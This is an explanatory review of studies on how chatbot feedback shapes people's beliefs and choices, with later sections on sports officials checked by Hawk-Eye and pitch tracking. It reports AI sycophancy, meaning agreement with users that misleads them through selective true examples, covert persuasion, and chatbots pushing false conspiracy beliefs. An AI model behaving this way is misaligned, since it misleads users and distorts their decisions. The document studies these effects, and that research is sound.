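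The chatbot could still mislead people with true claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points with GPT-4o without safeguards, 11.5 with the ordinary version and 5.1 with the restricted one. A person who checked each claim would have found most of them correct and still come away with a less accurate view.

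Evidence seems to make these conversations persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories, found that they were much less persuasive when they couldn't use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Together with Costello and colleagues' results, this suggests that people respond to what looks like evidence but can't check it during the conversation. By the definition used here, such a chatbot's influence is partly suggestion, even though people are listening to its reasons and not just following its verdict.

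The chatbots' effects on sharing were less symmetrical than their effects on belief, perhaps because people are more cautious about repeating a claim than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the percentage of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 points. When Claude or Grok had argued for it, that percentage rose by less than 9 points, and the rise could have been due to chance.

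### How long the effects last

The two effects are comparable in size, but no study compares how long they last. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Researchers can't ethically leave people with a false belief for two months to see whether it lasts. Costello and colleagues corrected it immediately by telling participants that the AI might have used false information and having a second chatbot rebut its claims.

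In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after this correction and ended about 6 points below its starting level. A detailed rebuttal and an admission of deceit can therefore reverse a false belief that is a few minutes old. Most people misled by a chatbot will get neither, and this result can't show whether their belief would fade by itself.

Studies of political persuasion give a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade, although most of their topics have no correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), about 14% remained after five to ten months. If false beliefs faded at a similar rate, most of the change would disappear within a few months, but some would last longer.

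A single conversation in an experiment may also be a poor guide to everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot that argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. Asking a chatbot to judge a decision is closer to the single conversation, because the person is inviting its opinion, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic.

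### A chatbot that agrees with the user

In all these experiments, the researchers or chance decided which side the chatbot took, but in ordinary use the user's opinion can decide it. A sycophantic AI, which puts agreement ahead of accuracy, can mislead people even without saying anything false, by choosing true examples that fit what they already think.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this would mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone has seen some evidence, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). They pick one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tell the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁. Bayes' rule gives the person's new belief in each hypothesis:

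p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁ | d₀)

Here p(d₁ | h) is how likely the example would be if h were true, and p(d₁ | d₀) is how likely the person thought the example was overall. p(d₁ | d₀) is the sum of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) over all hypotheses.

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its examples from the world as it is. As the examples accumulate, the person comes to favour whichever hypothesis predicts them best. If the true hypothesis is among those they are considering, the probability they assign to it approaches 1.

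A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if h* were true. The chance that it gives a particular example is then p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀), added up over every hypothesis the person might have picked. This is the same sum as p(d₁ | d₀). To find the average new belief, multiply the belief that each example would produce by the chance of getting that example, and add up the results. The two sums cancel, which leaves

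average new belief in h = [sum over all examples of p(d₁ | h)] × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

because the probabilities of all possible examples under any one hypothesis add up to 1. On average, people believe exactly what they believed before. The examples follow the pattern that people already expected, so they add no information about the world.

Individual people's beliefs do change, though. Suppose loan officers who handle very risky loans think the default rate among self-employed applicants is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, and it is actually 40%. Half of them tell a chatbot they suspect 60%, and the other half say 40%. The chatbot then shows each officer an old file. The probability she gives to the 60% rate rises from 50% to 60% if the loan defaulted and falls to 40% if it was repaid.

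A sycophantic chatbot shows defaults 60% of the time to officers who suspect the higher figure, so their belief in it rises to 52% on average. It shows defaults 40% of the time to the others, whose belief in the higher figure falls to 48%. The average across all officers stays at 50%. An unbiased chatbot would show defaults 40% of the time to everyone, and both groups would move towards the truth.

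As the two groups see more examples, their beliefs move far apart. If an officer keeps voicing her suspicion and sees 50 files, 30 of them defaults, she will be about 98% sure of the false figure. This can happen even if every file is genuine and she follows Bayes' rule perfectly, because she wrongly assumes that the files are typical.

### Looking for the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested this argument with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how sure they were, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The groups in the table differed in how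 the chatbot chose these later sequences.

| Later sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's default choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

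People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those who saw only sequences that fitted their guess, and both groups became more confident. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most people in the random group still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so many of them realized that they didn't know the answer. The difference between the default chatbot and the contradicting sequences is less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

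Uneven drop-out complicates these comparisons. In the random group, 16.1% of people didn't give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess. If the people who left were mostly those who were stuck, the 29.5% success rate overstates how well random sequences worked. But drop-out can't explain the main result, because even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, about 24% of the whole group would have succeeded, still four times the rate with the default chatbot. Drop-out matters more for the changes in confidence, because frustrated people may have been more likely to leave.

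Sequences that contradicted people's guesses helped less than random ones. The derivation suggests this is because a contradicting sequence is chosen in response to the person's guess, so it isn't a typical example of the rule. To someone who guesses "increases by two", the chatbot might show 2-8-14. This rules out the guess, but the numbers still increase in equal steps, so the person may move to another guess that is too narrow. A random sequence such as 48-6-20 rules out both equal steps and increasing order. People saw only two new sequences before their final guess, so it mattered how many wrong ideas each one could rule out. Batista and Griffiths didn't test this explanation.

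A chatbot that always disagrees is not a good fix for one that always agrees, because the replies of both depend on what the user thinks. Someone who wants to know whether a decision was sound would do better to ask for cases that the chatbot selects without knowing their opinion.

The puzzle was abstract, and the median participant finished the study in under six minutes. People usually know more about their own decisions than about a string of numbers, and they can look for evidence elsewhere. On the other hand, the default chatbot had no instructions to flatter users, and its examples all fitted the true rule, so users had no false statements to notice.

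### Whether facts or warnings help

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test two obvious remedies. Their simulated users started undecided between a true and a false claim and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule over 100 rounds of conversation. In each round, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot replied with a piece of evidence. The researchers counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

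When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of the users ended up deluded. Far fewer did when it could use only true evidence, but it could still mislead people by choosing which truths to mention. Even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, more users ended up deluded than with an impartial chatbot.

The second remedy was to warn users. Warned users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tried to estimate how many of them were sycophantic. They were misled far less often than unwarned users. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to detect. When the researchers combined the two remedies, true but selective evidence misled warned users more often than invented evidence did, probably because selective evidence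 is harder to recognise as sycophancy.

These results show what could happen to an ideal reasoner, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people. Chandra and colleagues reasonably argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised if people are too. However, the simulated users could get information only from the chatbot. A real person can talk to a friend or look something up, and a loan officer can open files that the chatbot didn't choose.

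### Getting one's own mistakes back as advice

An AI can also repeat people's errors back to them without praise or explicit agreement. In Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by how useful they would be in imaginary survival situations. They first ranked the items alone, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. The researchers compared the top six items in each ranking with those chosen by experts, giving more weight to the higher places.

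People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that weren't on the experts' list. People who made more of these errors tended to get recommendations from GPT-4o that also contained more errors. When GPT-4o repeated more of a person's own errors, both its advice and the person's final ranking were worse.

Koyuturk and colleagues call this "contextual sycophancy" but acknowledge that a tendency to please users may not be the cause. Language models tend to reuse what is already in the conversation, so a wrong item may become more likely to appear in the reply just because the user keeps mentioning it.

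GPT-4o may not have copied all the errors it shared with people. Some items may look useful to non-experts, and GPT-4o might have ranked them too high even without seeing a person's ranking. Similarly, Berger and colleagues found that people who had never seen an AI's answer often made the same mistakes as the AI. The researchers could have tested this by asking GPT-4o to rank the same items without showing it anyone's ranking.

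Halfway through the study, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing clearer prompts. The other learned to watch for a chatbot agreeing with them and to counter it, for instance by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Everyone then did two more ranking tasks.

Compared with the general tips, the training on sycophancy cut by about three-quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put items a person had misplaced in exactly the same wrong positions. But it didn't reduce the overall share of people's errors that appeared in its advice, and their final rankings were no more accurate.

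Even the improvement is uncertain. A related measure was how closely GPT-4o's order of the wrong items matched the person's. The group that learned about sycophancy started with closer matches, so some of the later fall in matching may have happened anyway. With only 60 people, the study could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Both groups had watched the video about sycophancy, so the comparison can't show whether a basic warning helped. The researchers have not yet analysed which strategies people used, so it is unclear whether the strategies failed or people didn't follow them.

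## Personal and moral choices with no correct answer to check against

Koyuturk and colleagues could compare people's survival rankings with a list chosen by experts. But people also ask chatbots to judge whether someone should have left their partner, become a nurse or reported a colleague for cheating, and no expert can supply the correct answer to questions like these.

### Why accuracy is hard to define

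Suppose a woman who gave up accountancy to become a teacher asks a chatbot whether she was right. She can't find out how her life as an accountant would have gone, just as a bank can't find out whether an applicant it declined would have repaid a loan. But the bank could approve some risky applicants at random and see how many repay, whereas she can't run that kind of experiment on her own career.

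She may also want things that conflict, such as a good income and more time with her children. The loan officer's best criterion depended on the bank's goals, which she could ask the bank about. The teacher may not know how she ranks her own goals, and teaching may change them. After five years she might care less about money and be glad she moved, but if she had stayed in accountancy, she might have become just as glad of that choice. Moral choices are harder still, because people can agree on all the facts and disagree about what they owe to others.

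Some of what the chatbot tells her can still be true or false, such as a claim that local teachers earn as much as accountants. But its overall verdict has no correct answer to check against, so researchers instead measure whether people's well-being improves later, whether their choices are consistent with principles they accept, or whether they endorse a choice after thinking it over. Researchers can also give similar people opposite verdicts and see whether both groups move equally far, which doesn't require knowing which verdict is right.

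### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, got their opposite verdicts from ChatGPT. Two weeks after its release in 2022, they repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. They received arguments both for and against the sacrifice, and kept three answers of each kind.

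They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States. Each person read one of the six answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person instead of five. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to save the five was to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

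In both dilemmas, people approved of the sacrifice more often after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge dilemma, most people sided with the argument they had read. The arguments had almost the same effect whether or not people knew they came from ChatGPT. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, by contrast, people switched answers much more often when they thought an AI disagreed with them.

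The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source, so the result applies best to people who paid attention. Krügel and colleagues planned this restriction in advance, but it may exaggerate the effect, because people who agreed with the advice may have remembered it better.

There was also no group without advice, so the results show that opposite advice led to different judgements, but not that both kinds had equal effects. One kind could have caused the whole difference.

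If ChatGPT's advice moved people equally toward either answer to the trolley problem, their judgement would depend on which answer it happened to give them. That wouldn't show that they were careless, since there are serious arguments on both sides.

People do resist some advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up this work with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions in much the same way as expert advice, but had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People's existing preferences evidently limited its influence, although those preferences aren't necessarily right. The quality of the reasons seems to matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

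### Whether people are better off later

Researchers can measure how people fare afterwards instead of deciding which choice was right. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice, but doing so brought no lasting gain in well-being.

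The 75% figure is self-reported, and some of those people may have done what they already intended to do. The well-being result is evidence against the idea that such conversations make people much happier on average, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. The effects of good and bad advice might have cancelled out, or good advice might have concerned matters too small to affect a general measure of well-being. Someone who follows good advice to leave a secure but miserable job may also feel worse for a while.

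Results can also depend on when researchers measure well-being. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to the relationship-seeking chatbots, but this benefit shrank with repeated conversations, and the chatbots didn't improve people's emotional or social health. Measuring only how people felt during the conversation would have made these chatbots look more helpful than they were.

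Well-being is a particularly poor measure of moral choices because it usually covers only the person who made the choice. Someone who never apologises might feel fine while their friends suffer.

Some studies instead measure how people's attitude to their choice changes. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by writing in an online journal. The researchers ran it with students and again with a national online sample. People who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. On its own, lower commitment could mean either that they had noticed real problems with a plan they had adopted too quickly or that the chatbot had unsettled a good one.

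### Verdicts on people's own conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots' verdicts on how people behaved in a conflict, which is the closest thing here to decision feedback. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, eleven language models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

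In two experiments with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set to endorse or disapprove of their actions. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who received approval and those who received disapproval.

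| | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The verdict also affected what people wrote to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after disapproval and 50% after approval. These are still measures of intention, and some people who meant to apologise may not have.

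In the imagined conflicts, the forum's vote is used in place of a correct answer, and the approving replies were wrong by that standard. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the vote may reflect one community's norms, but their findings about the models held up when they used other people's judgements.

The real conflicts had no such standard. Whether the chatbot approved was random, so it must have reassured some people who had behaved badly and criticised others who had done nothing wrong. People in the second group may have become too willing to apologise. The experiment shows that the chatbot's verdict influenced people, but not whether approval or disapproval brought them closer to a fair view of the conflict.

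The comparison also can't show whether approval made people surer of themselves, disapproval made them less sure, or both, because there was no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, but a group that thought about the conflict without any chatbot would have avoided that problem. Still, the approving chatbot in the third experiment endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems did, so many users probably get similar feedback.

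Participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were about 13% more inclined to return to an approving AI. Some called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing their view. User satisfaction is a bad substitute for ground truth because people can be pleased with replies that tell them nothing new, as the sycophantic examples do in Batista and Griffiths's Bayesian analysis.

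Researchers can check what a reply discusses without settling who was right. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Most people would accept that the other person's view is relevant to who was at fault, so a reply that raises it gives the reader something to think about even if they reject the verdict.

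### Real and displayed match scores on OkCupid

In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014) described how OkCupid, the dating website he co-founded, had shown some users false compatibility scores. The company wanted to know whether its scores predicted successful conversations because they measured compatibility or only because people believed them.

Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, explains how the score worked. Users answered questions, said which answers they wanted from a partner, and gave each question a weight, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". OkCupid calculated what share of the available points each person's answers earned from the other, and combined the two shares:

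match = √(share earned from A × share earned from B)

If one person's answers earned 90% and the other's earned 40%, the match was √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%.

According to Wade's *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014), OkCupid took pairs of users whose real match score was 30%, 60% or 90% and displayed one of these three scores at random, so the displayed score was wrong two-thirds of the time. OkCupid then measured the chance that a first message would lead to an exchange of at least four messages, which it counted as a real conversation. The table gives the results for the highest and lowest scores, as reported by Malysz, Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) and Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*.

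| | Displayed match 30% | Displayed match 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Real match 30% | about 10% | 17% |
| Real match 90% | 16% | 20% |

The average effect of each score is easy to calculate:

effect of the displayed score = ½ [(17 − 10) + (20 − 16)] = 5.5 points

effect of the real score = ½ [(16 − 10) + (20 − 17)] = 4.5 points

People who saw the same match percentage still had more conversations when their real match was higher, so they must have picked up something about their compatibility from profiles or messages. The displayed percentage had a separate effect of about the same size. Displaying 90% instead of 30% raised the chance of a conversation by 7 percentage points when the 90% was false and by 4 when it was true, so people showed no sign of responding more to a true percentage than to a false one.

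Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". He based this on a comparison of 17% with 16%, but he didn't report the number of pairs in each group, so readers can't tell whether the one-point difference is meaningful. He also gave no measure of uncertainty for the larger differences.

Four messages are also a weak sign that two people suit each other. One of Rudder's readers commented that scores above 90% had led her to go on dates with several people who bored her. She was giving them a chance because she trusted the site rather than because she liked them, and her trust may have been reasonable if the scores had usually been right. The "real" match was only OkCupid's estimate, so the experiment had no independent measure of compatibility.

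The false scores also made people more likely to send a first message. Among pairs with a real match of 30%, the chance of a first message was 14.2% when OkCupid displayed 30% and 16.9% when it displayed 90%. Multiplying these figures by the chance that a message led to a conversation gives about 1.4 conversations per hundred opportunities with the true score and 2.9 with the false one. The false score roughly doubled conversations between badly matched people, mostly by making a conversation more likely once someone had written.

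A false score may also have become partly true, because someone who expects to get on with a stranger may write more warmly and receive a warmer reply. Similarly, if a chatbot told the new teacher that she had chosen well, she might work harder because she believed the job was right for her. A verdict can change how a choice turns out while the person is still living with it, which isn't possible for a loan that has already defaulted.

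### The missing consent

OkCupid didn't ask these users for permission before showing them false scores, but it told them the correct ones afterwards. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, notes that university researchers running a similar experiment would typically need participants' informed consent and approval from an ethics board, and that OkCupid had neither. He also warns that universities could evade these rules by leaving such work to companies.

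Rudder defended the experiment in an interview (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014, *It's Not OK Cupid*). He said that the site's user agreement allowed it, that such tests were a normal part of running a website, and that only a small number of users had been misled. He argued that if OkCupid never tested its scores, it might be misleading all four million people who visited each month.

That is a good reason to test the scores, but not to skip consent. OkCupid could have asked for volunteers who accepted that some scores would be wrong. Volunteers might have trusted the scores less, making the results less realistic, but university researchers regularly accept that limitation. Correcting a score later also can't undo every effect, since a user who ignored a good match because of a false 30% may have lost the chance to meet that person.

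Researchers can sometimes avoid inventing verdicts. Krügel and colleagues used contradictory answers that ChatGPT had actually given. They obtained written consent, but misled some participants by telling them the advice came from a moral advisor.

### Comparing choices with rules that people accept

Another approach is to judge people's choices by their own principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with lotteries, where people can reasonably differ about how much risk to take. They asked 110 people, mostly students, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and later showed them where they had broken those rules.

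The researchers used six axioms, or rules, from economic theory. One is transitivity, meaning someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Another is that removing an option someone didn't want shouldn't change what they choose.

Participants had a reason to accept only rules they wanted to follow. If they accepted a rule, it could be used to make a choice for them that determined their payment. Otherwise, they made that choice themselves.

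Participants might also have accepted rules just because the researchers presented them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a control rule that had the opposite conclusion. The control for transitivity was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. On average, participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 11% of the time, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

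Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. In one example, someone chose a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the $7 lottery wasn't available, they chose the 40% chance of $6. Either preference is reasonable on its own, but together they break the rule about unwanted options, because removing the $7 lottery should not have changed the choice.

People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting an axiom evidently didn't help people follow it. Feedback could therefore help, since people may not notice when they break an axiom they believe in.

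Finally, participants saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices, with a neutral explanation. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they dropped the axiom and kept their choices. In 37% they left both unchanged.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. That seems fair for many of them, but some people may have changed a choice because they were nearly indifferent between the lotteries, or because they felt that a researcher who points out a conflict wants it removed. Participants could also revise conflicts with control rules they had accepted, and they were much more likely to drop control rules than axioms. This suggests they weren't fixing conflicts mechanically, though few people had accepted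 control rules.

A shorter online experiment included a test of whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. People with lower scores were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. They may have made more genuine mistakes, or been more inclined to go along with the correction.

### How far the method could carry over to AI feedback

An AI could apply the same procedure to everyday decisions. Suppose a man accepts the rule "If two friends let me down in the same way, I should treat them the same." He later tells a chatbot that he forgave Ana for cancelling dinner at the last minute but stopped speaking to Ben for doing the same. The chatbot points out the conflict and lets him change his mind about either friend, drop the rule or explain why the cases differ. This feedback wouldn't depend on the chatbot's view of how forgiving he should be.

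A control rule such as "If I forgive one friend, I should punish the next" is so obviously silly that it would catch only people who agree with anything. A chatbot's mistakes are usually more plausible. In a harder test, the chatbot would sometimes tell a participant that his decision conflicts with his principles when it doesn't, or that it conflicts with a rule he has rejected. If he revised his decision just as often in those cases, he would be complying with the chatbot rather than applying his own principles. Participants would need to know beforehand that some reports might be false.

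The method works well for lotteries because the researchers can state exactly when a choice breaks a rule. In everyday decisions, someone has to judge whether two cases are alike when, for example, Ben may have cancelled five times before or Ana's child may have been ill. If the chatbot makes that judgement, its own opinion can influence the feedback again. Even when the conflicts are real, it can steer the user by choosing which to mention, for instance only those involving friends he had treated too harshly.

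Consistency is also a limited goal. He could satisfy the rule by cutting off Ana as well, which would make him more consistent but no kinder. People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised the choices in front of them, but that doesn't show they would follow the rule better in new choices a week later. To count as a learning signal, even by the person's own standards, a chatbot's feedback would have to improve those later choices.

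### When the standard itself has been influenced

What people endorse on reflection may depend on who prompted them to reflect. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that existing methods of testing whether people regard violating an axiom as a mistake, including Nielsen and Rehbeck's, involve a sort of "education" or "preaching". Even neutral wording can suggest that conflicts are bad, and a clear diagram can make a rule look more compelling than it would in ordinary life. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* sets out a related experiment on whether presenting lotteries more transparently changes which choices people regard as mistakes.

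Krügel and colleagues' study shows how serious this problem can be. In it, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, while only 67% thought the other participants would have. If participants had been right about themselves, the judgements they said they would have made without the advice should have been similar whichever advice they had read, but these judgements still differed according to the advice.

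When someone endorses a decision after talking to a chatbot, the conversation may have produced both the decision and the endorsement. Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure has an advantage here because people accept the rules before anyone points out that their choices conflict with them. But the advantage disappears if a chatbot also helped choose the rules, and someone who has talked to one for months may no longer be able to say which of their principles they held before.

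The objection shouldn't rule out every influence, because people have always reflected with the help of friends, books and arguments, and changing one's mind for a good reason is part of reflection. A fairer check is whether the endorsement holds up after people hear a good case for the other side. Suppose a chatbot tells new teachers, at random, that they were right or wrong to change careers, and each later hears the best argument for the opposite verdict. If the two groups then reach similar views, the first verdict had little lasting effect. If they still disagree, their endorsement partly reflects which verdict they heard first.

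## Sports officials whose calls are checked by machine

A line call in tennis has a correct answer, and cameras can find it to within a few millimetres. The same is nearly true of pitch calls in baseball, where an umpire makes hundreds in a game. The cameras record where the ball went whether or not anyone disputes the call, so researchers can check thousands or millions of expert decisions. They can also see which kinds of mistake became more or less common after machines began checking officials' calls.

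This evidence is limited because nobody chose at random which officials to check. Sports authorities also brought in the machines along with incentives, new rules and public corrections, any of which can change an official's calls without teaching them anything.

### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that reconstructs a tennis ball's path and works out where it bounced, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, players at top tournaments could use it to challenge an umpire's call. They had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. A screen showed the ball's path to the whole stadium, and if the umpire had been wrong, the call changed.

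Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared 109 men's tennis matches played without Hawk-Eye reviews with 589 played with them. Hawk-Eye had already recorded the earlier matches for television, so the researchers could check the calls in both periods. For the later matches they also needed records of the challenges, because a mistake corrected on review would otherwise have looked like a correct call. They scored each match's crew of up to ten officials as a whole.

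Before the reviews, umpires misjudged only 0.6% of all bounces, but 13.9% of those within 100 mm of a line and 32.9% of those within 20 mm. Once the reviews began, the error rate within 100 mm fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between points and matches, that fall could be due to chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger for balls that landed 20 to 100 mm from a line. The error rate on these fell from about 9% to 7% for serves and from 8% to 6% for other shots, perhaps because umpires were watching more carefully.

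For balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the error rate rose by 34%, from about 25% to 33%. Umpires had started calling more of the closest balls in (49%, up from 42.8%), whichever side of the line they landed on. The published figures also allow a rough calculation of the umpires' sensitivity (how well they told balls that were in from balls that were out) and criterion (how much evidence they needed before calling a ball in).

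| Balls within 20 mm of a line | Without reviews | With reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Landed in, umpire called "in" | 60% | 64% |
| Landed out, umpire called "in" | 25% | 33% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The drop in sensitivity could be due to chance, so on the hardest calls umpires seem to have shifted their calls without a change in how well they could tell "in" from "out". Almog and colleagues reached the same conclusion by plotting the share of "in" calls against the ball's position. The curves for the two periods were about equally steep near the line.

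### Why umpires called more balls in

The reviews made wrongly calling a ball out more awkward for an umpire than wrongly calling one in. If he wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge correctly gives the point to the challenger. If he wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped and can't resume from the same position. He then has to judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and either replay the point or award it, which may infuriate one of the players.

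To estimate how much umpires disliked being overruled, Almog and colleagues modeled an umpire as weighing the effort of watching closely against the psychological penalty of being wrong. They used the matches without reviews to estimate how much effort accuracy took, then worked out which penalties would explain the calls in the later matches. If the penalty for every mistake was 1 before reviews, the penalty for a false "out" that a review overturned was now 1.37, which is why the paper estimates that umpires cared 37% more about false "out" calls. The penalty for an overturned false "in" was 0.90, which was not significantly different from 1. In the model, the extra penalty applies only when a player challenges, and players challenged about 45% of false "out" calls, so the average penalty for a false "out" rose by only about 17%.

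A leading official who helped to bring in Hawk-Eye said that umpires had no explicit instruction to call more close balls in. The men's tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in this period, so they weren't trying to improve their evaluations. The most natural remaining explanation is that they feared being corrected in public. The shift was clearest in the early rounds, which tend to have less skilled umpires.

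But umpires may also have learned from the reviews. Before the reviews, they wrongly called out 40% of the balls that landed just in, and wrongly called in 25% of those that landed just out. A possible reason, from research cited by Almog and colleagues, is that a moving object appears slightly further along its path than it is. With the reviews, the two error rates were nearly equal, at about 36% and 33%. Umpires who noticed on the big screen that they called too many balls out might have corrected themselves in this way. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, which would fit either slow learning or a growing dislike of being overruled.

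The results on serves count against the explanation that umpires learned from the feedback. On serves within 20 mm of a line, their total error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, and it should not have risen if they had learned something useful. The model can't show whether they learned, because it assumes that any change in their calls came from their dislike of being overruled.

### Baseball umpires who receive grades

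In baseball, if the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike or a ball. It's a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to his chest, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. A fast pitch reaches the plate in less than half a second and is above it for about a hundredth of a second.

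Major League Baseball had pitch-tracking cameras in every stadium by 2008. In 2009 it agreed with the umpires' union on incentives tied to the cameras' measurements. Unlike the tennis umpires, baseball umpires therefore received feedback on their calls and had a reason to act on it.

Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 calls that 121 umpires made between 2008 and 2015. Their model gives the chance that an umpire will call a pitch a strike:

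P(strike) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(β(d − α))]

Here d is the distance of the pitch from the centre of the umpire's zone, and α is the distance at which he is equally likely to call a strike or a ball. So α marks the edge of his personal strike zone and is similar to a criterion. β, his consistency, measures how sharply his calls change at that edge and is similar to sensitivity. If β is 8.5, with distances in feet, he will call a strike on 67% of pitches an inch inside his edge and on 33% of pitches an inch outside it. If β rises by a third, those figures become 72% and 28%.

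Umpires' consistency rose by about a third from 2008 to 2015. The average strike zone they called also moved closer to the rulebook width of 17 inches, narrowing from about 24 inches to 23.

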